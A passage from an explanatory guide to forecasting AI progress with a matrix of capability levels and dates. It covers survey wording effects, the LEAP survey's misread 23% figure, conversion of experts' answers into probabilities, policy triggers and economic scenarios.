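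But a probability for an entire story is nearly useless. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems in the story end up with, and points out that any specific detail of this kind will be unlikely. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of being right in all of them. A detailed scenario will therefore always have a tiny probability, however carefully it was researched, and a vague one will look more likely merely because it contains fewer details.

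Each detail added to a story makes it less likely, so it is better to assign probabilities to the cells and none to the stories. "Level B by 2032" is a claim that someone can eventually check, and its probability doesn't fall when a writer adds a chapter about Chinese espionage. Writers can list the cells each story passes through, so that readers can look up how likely its pace is. Officials can still prepare for the unlikely cells, as they do for floods with a 1% chance of happening in any year.

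## Asking experts for levels and dates

No measured trend reaches the top rows of a matrix, so most published figures for those rows come from asking people. Their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the largest survey of AI researchers so far, two ways of asking about the same capability level gave dates 17 years apart, and two levels that mean almost the same thing got dates 69 years apart.

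### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

A survey can fix the year and ask for a probability ("How likely is Level 2 to be reached by the end of 2032?"), or fix a probability and ask for the year ("By the end of which year is there a 50% chance that Level 2 will have been reached?"). The answers should match, so someone who says "50%" to the first question should say "2032" to the second.

Fixed-years answers can go directly into the cells if the survey uses the matrix's own column dates. Fixed-probabilities answers need converting first, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts do, but a planner can learn more from them about people who expect a level to arrive late. If someone expects Level 2 around 2080, their figures for 2028, 2032 and 2045 will all be close to zero, and a planner can't tell from those figures whether they expect it around 2080 or never.

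Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 questionnaire, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces, fixed three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked respondents for the year by which HLMI, in its older and looser sense, would have each probability of existing.

In a 2018 survey published in 2019, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee asked people at three AI conferences about several levels of capability. Some questions fixed the date and asked what share of paid human tasks AI could handle by then. The median answers were 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Other questions fixed the share and asked for the date. The median respondent thought AI would have an even chance of handling 90% of those tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. The date for an "almost all tasks" row can therefore move by decades depending on whether "almost all" means 90% or 99%.

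AI Impacts has compared the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms. According to its *FAQ*, it has run four surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, and its subtitle summarizes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 round had more respondents, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail.

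For that round, the team emailed 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. They kept the invitation vague about the topic to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on the future of AI. They randomly assigned half the respondents to give the probability of each milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half to give the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For HLMI, they asked about 40 years instead of 50, an old mistake they kept so that surveys stayed comparable.

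The two halves disagreed widely about HLMI:

| Form of question | Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 17 | 2040 |
| Fixed years | 34 | 2057 |
| Both combined | 24 | 2047 |

The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. The 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. So a planner who compares a fixed-years survey from one year with a fixed-probabilities survey from another could easily mistake the effect of different wording for a change in expert opinion.

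Grace and colleagues don't explain the difference. People who are unsure may choose cautious answers in both forms. A cautiously low probability for a given year pushes the 50% date later. But someone who has to name a year for "90%" will usually name one within a human lifetime or two, even if they doubt that the level will ever be reached, and that pulls the whole answer earlier. If this is right, neither form shows what people really think, because many have no settled view until asked.

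With a large sample, it is best to copy AI Impacts by giving each form of the question to half the respondents and publishing both results. A panel of twelve is too small to split, so its members could instead answer in one form, see what their answers imply in the other, and revise whichever looks wrong.

### Combining the answers

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, giving that person's probability of HLMI by every future year. 2047 is when the average of all these curves passed 50%, not the middle respondent's answer.

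Averaging experts' probabilities can produce a figure that none of them believes. If half the respondents give Level 2 a 90% chance by 2040 and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 data, advises against quoting a single year for similar reasons. It recommends giving at least two points on the curve and suggests also reporting the spread among experts.

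For a matrix, averaging has a practical advantage over taking medians. Suppose three people divide 100% among "none", "Level 1" and "Level 2 or higher" for 2032:

| | None | Level 1 | Level 2 or higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
| Person 2 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| Person 3 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Average | 37% | 35% | 28% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% |

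The medians add up to only 50%, whereas the averages always add up to 100%. If the same people fill in every cell and each person's table passes the two consistency checks, the averages pass them too.

Individuals often fail those checks. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 people, about one in thirteen, because these respondents gave lower probabilities for later years than for earlier ones. Others entered a calendar year instead of a number of years. An online form can catch both mistakes while the respondent can still fix them.

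### Every task or every occupation

The larger puzzle in these surveys concerns the level axis. Some respondents dated HLMI, which covers every task, and others dated full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. The averaged curves gave these dates:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2022 survey | 2029 | 2060 |
| HLMI, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 2022 survey | 2050 | 2164 |
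| Full automation of labour, 2023 survey | 2037 | 2116 |

Experts gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. They gave full automation a chance well under 50% by that year, reaching 50% only in 2116, 69 years later. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because an occupation is either a big task or a bundle of smaller ones. If machines can do every task, they can apparently do every occupation too, or will be able to soon afterwards, so full automation should be about as likely as HLMI by any given date.

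Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment, which would explain a long delay. But both definitions included an instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have ignored it, though it is hard to see why they would do so in only one of the two questions.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why people gave different dates for HLMI and full automation, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Only the full automation question came after respondents had dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated.

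The second difference seems the more promising explanation. People who have thought of the hardest job they can will date "every occupation" by that job, whereas "every task" brings no particular task to mind and so may sound like "most tasks". If so, the later date comes from respondents who took the word "every" seriously. Their choices of hardest job are doubtful, though. The largest group of answers named computing and mathematical occupations, which are close to the respondents' own, and on average they expected surgeons to become automatable before AI researchers.

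There is also some evidence for the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they started working in it. Extending each estimate in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But one area reaching human level is a much smaller achievement than all of them reaching it, so these estimates can't settle which date is right.

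AI Impacts' reanalysis pools the two questions to deal with the gap between their answers. It gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling is sensible if both questions describe the same event. Before using either survey date, a planner who wants separate rows for tasks and occupations should ask one group of people about both, side by side, and let them explain any difference.

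The surveys also covered the takeoff interval. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty. Mowshowitz objects in *AI Impacts Survey* (2023) that a machine built so differently from a person and better at literally everything would already be vastly better on the day it arrived. This follows from the "all tasks" problem described earlier. The 10% figure is therefore weak evidence about the interval between two ordinary rows, and a takeoff question should start from a level that people can picture.

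### The 23% that wasn't a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of the same AI experts, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions). Members of the public also answer some questions.

One question in the first round fixed the date at the end of 2030 and described three levels of AI, in slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Economists have since made forecasts conditional on these scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can review scientific literature like a capable PhD student and do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots can make a cup of coffee, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer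 and independently develops new cancer cures. The moderate scenario is in between.

The question covered what AI systems could do rather than how widely they were adopted. A system counted only if it cost no more than a human professional's pay for the same time, and it usually had to be at least as reliable as professionals. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

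Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that respondents had not given probabilities of rapid or slow progress, although those figures look like part of the 2030 column of a matrix. Respondents had to consider which of the three scenarios would match the world *best*. A world where AI made no progress after 2025 would match "slow" best, though it contains almost nothing the scenario describes. A world with superhuman programmers but no new cancer cures might match "rapid" best. The institute accepted this and agreed to add the missing words.

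A more serious problem was that respondents were not forecasting AI directly. They had to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. titotal, another forum writer, analysed the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). The report had mixed up three questions:

- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
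- What is the chance that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid"?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

In titotal's example, an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel is fallible and leans towards excitement: it will pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

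0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

So an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely would give a 36% chance that the panel will choose "rapid". Even if the panel had no bias towards "rapid" and was 10% likely to be wrong in either direction, the expert's answer would be 28%, still above 23%.

To answer the third question, the one on the form, the expert must give a single number for the share of panellists who will choose "rapid". Suppose that share will be 90% if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. If the institute scores answers by their squared error, as titotal reports it does, the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two, again 36%. If it scored them by the absolute size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely outcome.

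On the same assumptions, someone who answers "23%" to the third question believes that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance, since 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.04 ≈ 0.23. Few panellists are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question came with three and a half pages of scenario descriptions and no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One respondent, a superforecaster, later admitted misreading it. The published 23% probably mixes answers to all three questions, and nobody can now separate them.

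Bouchard mainly objected that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress. Respondents had no option below it, so even sceptics had to choose a scenario in which robots can make coffee. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand, and noted that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Presenting this scenario as the slowest might also push people's other answers upwards.

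A co-author of the report replied that "best match" already covers slower worlds, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The institute's forecasts have held up better for software than for robots. By November 2026 the best models were succeeding at about half of METR's week-long tasks, so completing half of all eight-hour freelance jobs no longer seems an ambitious forecast for 2030. The design is still a mistake, because a column of a matrix needs a "none of these" row. Without one, people who expect the slow scenario and people who expect nothing at all both answer "slow".

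### The institute's reply

The institute corrected the report to state that experts, on average, expect 23% of LEAP panellists to say that the world best matches the rapid scenario. The institute also defended asking about the panel's vote. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so nobody can objectively score a forecast that it will be. The vote will have a definite result, so the institute can eventually learn who predicts well.

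Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking respondents to predict their colleagues' answers separates a respondent's stubbornness from the evidence. Someone who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful prediction of what colleagues will say. Karger also thought critics were exaggerating the effect on the report, which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence.

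titotal accepts that the mistake affects one question out of 18, but points out that few of the others concerned AI progress as a whole. Bob's case also shows the weakness of the defence. A 50% answer could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is an even bet and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. One number can't distinguish them.

titotal's solution is to ask separate questions: how likely each scenario is, which one the panel will most often choose, and how many panellists will agree if the respondent turns out to be right. The first gives planners the figure they need, and the institute can score the others. This costs respondents a few more minutes, which seems a small price for knowing what their answers mean.

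### From "2050" to a cell

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, so the question fixed a capability level (a row) instead of the year 2030 (a column). It also asked when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was 2050, which Lee's article compared with "AGI 2027".

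The definition of AGI is fairly precise. Besides the cost limit mentioned earlier, it requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. This falls somewhere between Levels 1 and 2 of the sample grid. (A footnote in the same post describes AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is closer to Level 2.)

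As in the first wave, the forecast is about whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A clear definition makes this less of a problem than it was for "rapid progress", since the panel has less to argue about, but there is still some delay between a system's arrival and the vote.

The institute split the question in two. It first asked respondents how likely this was to happen before 2100, and the median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. It then asked what year they would expect it if it did happen before 2100. The median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

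It is easy to read 2047 as the year when superforecasters think AGI becomes more likely than not. But the 2047 median leaves out the 20% of futures in which nothing happens this century. To find the overall probability, multiply the two answers:

P(AGI by 2047) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2047, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The cell for 2047 should therefore contain 40%, not 50%. The experts also gave quartiles, so we can convert more of their row:

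| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |
| Later or never | – | 20% |

The overall median is the date when the middle column reaches 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. Drawing a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts this at about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. If the experts had given AGI less than a 50% chance this century, there would be no overall median before 2100, but the conditional question would still have produced a plausible year.

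These conversions are approximate because they multiply two medians, and the respondent with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. The institute could get exact figures by multiplying each respondent's two answers and then combining the products.

The same straight-line method puts the experts' probability of AGI by 2045, the last column of the sample grid, at about 31%. A planner who used only the headline figures would see a median just five years later and might enter about 45%.

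Wave 8 also repeated a column question from 2025. Panellists divided 100% among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society, according to how likely they thought AI was to be at each level in 2040. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, for a total of 70% at Level 8 or above.

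The scale measures impact, not capability, so it can't supply the rows of a capability matrix. But its format is good because respondents give probabilities directly, the levels range from trivial to epochal, and the institute could compare the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. In this group, the average expected level rose over nine months by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, and a change in who answered can't explain those rises.

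### Whose answers?

AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues stress that they have no special training in forecasting. Only 7.6% of those in the 2023 survey had thought extensively about when AI might become smarter than people. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it solved a famous open problem in mathematics, which puts the solution in the 2040s at the earliest, but AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

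Todd compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters, despite their skill, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

LEAP's short-term forecasts fit this pattern. In Wave 8, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. By November the best models had a 50% horizon of about a work week. If the usual four- to sixfold gap applies, their 80% horizon was around 7 to 10 hours. The median expert had given an even chance of reaching an eight-hour horizon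 by 2030.

Moving every expert date a few years earlier to correct for this would be risky for the higher rows. People who underestimate progress on software tasks may still be right that some occupations will remain beyond AI for decades, and LEAP's AGI threshold depends on the last of those occupations. Which group gives earlier dates also varies. In Wave 8, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both the eight-hour horizon and AGI.

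It is better to show each group's row separately than to average them. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that all white-collar work will be automated before 2028, while the LEAP experts' figures imply only a 20% chance of reaching a comparable level by 2039. Part of that difference comes from the six months between the forecasts, but most of it is real disagreement between people who have thought hard about the subject. An average would match neither group's view and would hide their disagreement, which is the most important fact about the row.

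### Questions that fit the matrix

Large surveys have already used all of the forms below, so a planner needs to change only the levels and dates:

| What to fill in | Question |
|---|---|
| One column | "What is the highest level AI will have reached by the end of 2032? Divide 100% among: none of these, Level 1, Level 2, Level 3." |
| One row, for half the respondents | "How likely is it that Level 2 will have arrived by the end of 2028? By the end of 2032? By the end of 2045?" |
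| The same row, for the other half | "By the end of which calendar year does Level 2 have a 10% chance of having arrived? 50%? 90%? Write 'never' where no year is late enough." |
| A takeoff interval | "Suppose Level 2 arrives at the end of 2032. How likely is Level 3 within the next two years? Within thirty?" |

The full threshold for each level should be on the same page as the question, with a reminder that the threshold concerns what AI can do, not how many people use it. Respondents should also know whether to allow for wars, recessions and government restrictions. None of the questions has the form "If it happens this century, when?", so no one has to convert the answers afterwards.

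The column and row questions overlap on purpose. Someone who gives 30% to Level 2 and 10% to Level 3 in the column question implies a 40% chance of reaching Level 2 by the end of 2032. If the same person answers 25% in the row question, the form can show both figures and prompt them to choose the one they meant.

Organisers should test new wording before sending it to a whole panel. Grace and colleagues tested their new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. Asking five people to explain each answer aloud would probably have exposed the problem with LEAP's 23%, because at least one would have talked about AI instead of the panel. If the organisers also want a question about the panel's future vote, so that they can score it, they should put it on a separate page at the end.

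## Using the matrix for decisions and revising it

You can test a plan by checking, for each cell of the matrix, whether you would need each measure in that future and whether you could have it ready in time. The cell descriptions should leave out the measures being tested, because otherwise you can't tell what difference they make. The Government Office for Science left all UK policy interventions out of its 2030 scenarios for this reason.

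Suppose a government is considering three measures at the end of 2026:

- A new unemployment insurance system that could support millions of office workers at once. It takes six years to build, and the country will need it from Level 2 onwards.
- A corps of inspectors for data centres that run Level 3 systems. It takes two years to build and has nothing to do before Level 3.
- A public team that tests new AI models. It takes a year to build and is useful in every cell, even if AI never reaches Level 1.

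For the insurance system, the date of Level 2 makes a large difference:

| Level 2 arrives at the end of | If work starts in January 2027 | If work starts when Level 2 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 years without cover | 6 years without cover |
| 2035 | Ready 3 years early | 6 years without cover |
| 2045 | Ready 13 years early | 6 years without cover |

Probabilities can be used to estimate how much a delay lowers the chance of being ready in time. If B in the illustrative table with levels A, B and C is treated as Level 2, then Level 2 has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. A system begun now would be finished at that point, so it has a 50% chance of being ready first (counting futures where Level 2 never arrives). If work starts four years later, the system will be ready at the end of 2036. Level 2 has a 25% chance of arriving in 2033–2040, and about half of that falls before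 2037, so the chance of being ready first drops to roughly 38%.

The same table gives Level 2 a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. In those futures, even a system begun now would come at least four years late. The government therefore also needs a cheap stopgap, such as cash payments through the existing tax system.

By contrast, the government can wait for Level 2 before recruiting the inspectors, whether Level 3 arrives in 2032 or 2045, provided the takeoff interval is at least two years. If the interval is only one year, the inspectors will start work a year late. The government could avoid this by recruiting at Level 1, or by passing the law and training a small core of inspectors now.

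Moving one axis at a time shows what each decision depends on:

| Measure | If every level arrives ten years later | If AI never gets past Level 2 | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance system | Work can start later | Still useful | Date |
| Inspectors | Recruitment still starts at Level 2 | No use | Level |
| Testing team | Start now | Start now | Neither |

The decision to build the insurance system also depends on the level, since nobody would build it if AI were going to stay below Level 1. But the system takes so long to build that the government has to decide before it knows which level AI will reach.

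Sarma and colleagues divide policies in a similar way. Some, such as building technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination, are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others depend on the timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if advanced AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it isn't.

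Many people argue for planning around early dates because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously but point out that it can justify almost any precaution. Premature regulation also does less visible harm, such as preventing research and imposing rules that small companies can't afford to follow. In the example, this is a reason to start with the testing team and to examine closely what the insurance system would cost if it stood idle until 2045.

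### Triggers for action

Sarma and colleagues recommend basing each kind of policy on different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, even before anyone sells it, and should assume the earlier plausible dates. Support for research and infrastructure should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but the government has to build the means of delivering it years beforehand.

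A treasury would therefore use the forecast date of Level 2 to decide when to build the insurance system, and unemployment figures to decide when to switch it on. If it waited for the unemployment figures before building the system, it would be six years late.

The report also suggests triggers for reconsidering a whole plan. One is AI that can complete multiweek software projects on its own. The date of this trigger depends on the success rate required, which the report doesn't state. If the latest doubling time holds, the best models' 50% time horizon would reach two work weeks in about March 2027, but their 80% horizon wouldn't reach that length until late 2027.

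Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such triggers as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were expected to last for years, yet no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people will dispute their significance when they are reached.

The same history could support the opposite conclusion. If governments explain away every milestone, a commitment made in advance may be the only thing that gets them to act. One compromise is to make small steps automatic and leave large ones to ministers' judgement. When AI reaches Level 1, for instance, money for training inspectors might become available at once, and ministers might have to meet within a month and publish their conclusions, but they would still decide whether to restrict data centres.

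### From capability levels to economic effects

A finance ministry also needs to know what a capability level would do to growth and jobs. Two recent estimates of these effects differ widely.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy under LEAP's three scenarios for AI in 2030. Under the rapid scenario, experts expected annual growth to rise to around 4%, while the economists alone expected 3.5%. The median forecast without any condition was 2.5%. Experts also expected the rapid scenario to reduce the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050, with about half of the fall due to AI.

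Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, reach 15.4% growth in their extreme scenario. They built a model of the economy and chose three sets of assumptions for it. Capability and adoption enter the model separately, and multiplying them gives the share of work that people or companies do with AI:

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
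|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work within AI's reach | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| Share of that work on which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| **Cognitive work done with AI** | **6%** | **19%** | **48%** |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

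More capable AI doesn't explain the gap between 4% and 15%. LEAP's rapid scenario assumes more capability in some ways, since it includes robots that can help in any home or factory, while Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics.

Adoption probably explains much of it. Karger and colleagues told respondents that their scenarios described capability alone, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay adoption. The extreme scenario assumes that people use AI for 60% of the cognitive work it could do. If that figure were 20%, as in the modest scenario, people would do only 16% of cognitive work with AI, less than in the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that the extreme scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and quick adoption.

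The two figures also describe different periods. The 15.4% is growth in a single year of very rapid change, and the model stops in 2030. The economists' 3.5% is a forecast for 2050, so a short boom followed by slower growth could in principle fit both. The 3.5% comes from people's expectations, which Karger and colleagues collected, whereas Korinek and colleagues derived the 15.4% from certain assumptions and gave no probabilities.

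The model's results depend on how readily investors supply more capital, such as chips and data centres, when returns rise. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. This gain falls to 21% if the supply of capital is much less responsive and rises to 43% if it is perfectly responsive. A separate RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster, which is between the other two results.

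In the economists' version of a rapid scenario, a treasury would have decades to adjust to a smaller workforce, while the extreme scenario brings mass unemployment within about three years. The treasury shouldn't average these figures, because its tax plan should work in both cases. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast it will arrive. Better forecasts of arrival dates would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

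Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The answers for four of the tasks come close to a full capability-by-timing matrix:

| Share of adults who say AI can do it | Already (August 2026) | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine business emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| A working software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
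| A small online business with no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| A Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

These are shares of people, so they can't go into the cells as probabilities. But the survey also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone or with a person, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a new job. Korinek and colleagues ran each complete set of answers through the model. In the median result, GDP in 2030 was 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The median respondent expected more capable AI than that scenario assumes, but also expected people to use it for only two-fifths of what it could do.

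### When to add a third axis

Two axes leave out how widely people use AI, whether it remains under human control, how few companies or countries own it, and whether governments cooperate. Each can matter as much as the capability level. But adding a three-step adoption axis to a three-by-three grid makes 27 cells, and adding a three-step control axis as well makes 81, which is too many to test a plan against carefully.

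A factor deserves its own axis when it changes which measure would work. For example, a tax on AI companies' profits could pay for the insurance system if those companies are domestic. In the UK's Transformation Economy scenario, the profits go mostly overseas, so the tax would raise little whenever the level arrives. A factor that only delays the same effect doesn't need an axis. If employers would take five years to adopt Level 2 systems, the labour ministry can add five years to the arrival date and plan for that.

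In another example, Korinek and colleagues kept the capability, adoption and productivity gains of their substantial scenario but used the extreme scenario's assumptions about how far AI replaces workers and how hard it is for them to find new jobs. They also made capital less responsive. GDP was still 7.2% above its level without AI, close to the original 8.3%. But total income from work went from 1.4% above its level without AI to about 7% below it. Protecting the incomes of cognitive workers would have taken 84% of the gain in GDP. A ministry of labour therefore needs to distinguish these two futures, even though a GDP forecaster could treat them as one.

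A third axis needn't cover the whole grid, even when it is worth having. The ministry could split only the cells where the extra factor changes its decision, for instance "Level 2 by 2032, AI mostly assists workers" and "Level 2 by 2032, AI mostly replaces them". The Government Office for Science made a similar distinction in 2026, when it separated labour displacement from adoption. Its 2023 scenarios had combined how widely people use AI with its effect on their jobs.

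Some measures could also change the probabilities in the matrix. As Sarma and colleagues note, a minister can't tell from a 20% forecast whether a particular policy would raise or lower that probability. Peter McCrory, one of Korinek's co-authors, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize". If the inspectors might delay Level 3, the government needs separate sets of probabilities for the scenarios with and without them.

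### What new evidence changes

Evidence about the pace of progress moves the whole staircase of ticks to the left or right. Evidence about what AI finds difficult moves one step relative to the others:

| Observation | Likely change to the matrix |
|---|---|
| Time horizons start doubling every seven months instead of every four | Later dates for every level still ahead, especially the highest |
| A war halts chip production for two years | Later dates for every level still ahead, by a similar amount |
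| AI completes month-long software projects but still can't choose a good research topic | A longer gap between Level 1 and Level 2 |
| More computing power brings smaller and smaller gains | More probability on "later or never" for the highest levels |
| Robots improve faster than expected | Earlier dates, but only for levels that include physical tasks |

The passing of time is evidence too. If a level hasn't arrived by date *s*, its probability of arriving by a later date *t* becomes

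[P(T ≤ t) − P(T ≤ s)] ÷ [1 − P(T ≤ s)]

In the illustrative table, Level B has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. If 2028 ends without it, the chance of it arriving by the end of 2032 falls to (50 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 33%. This calculation leaves out anything else people have learned by then.

How much a delay in reaching Level B changes the forecast for Level C depends on how the forecaster links the two. Carla and Dev, the forecasters who agreed on every cell, both began with a 28% chance of Level C by 2032. If B hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, Carla's figure drops to 4%, because Carla expects progress to be either fast throughout or slow throughout. Dev's drops only to 27%, because Dev expected C to follow almost directly after a somewhat later B.

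Revising the matrix once a year may be too slow. Sarma and colleagues point out that yearly assessments would come too late to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend continuously tracking several indicators, including time horizons, private benchmarks and researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them. A planner could check these every month but revise the matrix only when one of them would change a cell's probability by more than, say, five percentage points.

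### Scenarios overtaken by events

A scenario's capability level can go out of date quickly. The OECD's lowest scenario for 2030, Progress Stalls, puts the 50% time horizon for software tasks at 4.6 hours. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and published the scenario in February 2026. That month, METR estimated the best model's time horizon at about 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, but its lower bound of 5.3 hours was already above the OECD's 2030 figure.

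The OECD's four hours may be an 80% figure, since one of its charts shows its scenarios at 80% success. Horizons at 80% are usually four to six times shorter than at 50%, so 12 hours at 50% corresponds to only two or three hours at 80%. If the four hours is an 80% figure, AI hadn't yet passed it in February but had by November, when the 80% horizon was probably 7 to 10 hours. On either reading, AI passed the 2030 level within a year of publication.

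Progress could still stall. If it stopped tomorrow, AI would still have a time horizon of about a work week in 2030. The OECD's scenario combined a prediction about the path (progress soon stops) with one about the level (tasks of a few hours), and only the predicted level for software is out of date. A matrix should mark the four-hour row as reached and keep whatever probability the planner gives to a plateau at a higher level. Planners need to check the scenario's other abilities separately, because a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence about robotics or social skills.

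The Government Office for Science responded to the same problem by rewriting its scenarios. It built the first set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025. It reports that the time horizon at about 50% success rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. For the 2026 edition, it kept the method and most of the original uncertainties, moved limits on computing power and other inputs into the capability axis, and replaced all the supporting evidence. It also updated the outcomes that define each end of its scales.

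The lowest capability score now represents AI more capable than today's systems. In Slow Burn (score 1), progress slows but doesn't stop, and the office's first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. This keeps the scenarios useful for planning, but none of them covers AI that stays exactly as it was in June 2026. Someone who expects that has to choose a scenario with more capable AI, much as sceptics in LEAP's first survey had to choose "slow".

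Moving the bottom of a scale also makes old and new scores incomparable. If AI climbs from 1 to 3 on the old scale and the planner then redefines 3 as the new 1, a chart of the scores shows a decline. Planners should therefore keep the old thresholds in the matrix, with the dates AI reached them, even if they no longer use them for planning. They also need them to score earlier forecasts fairly.

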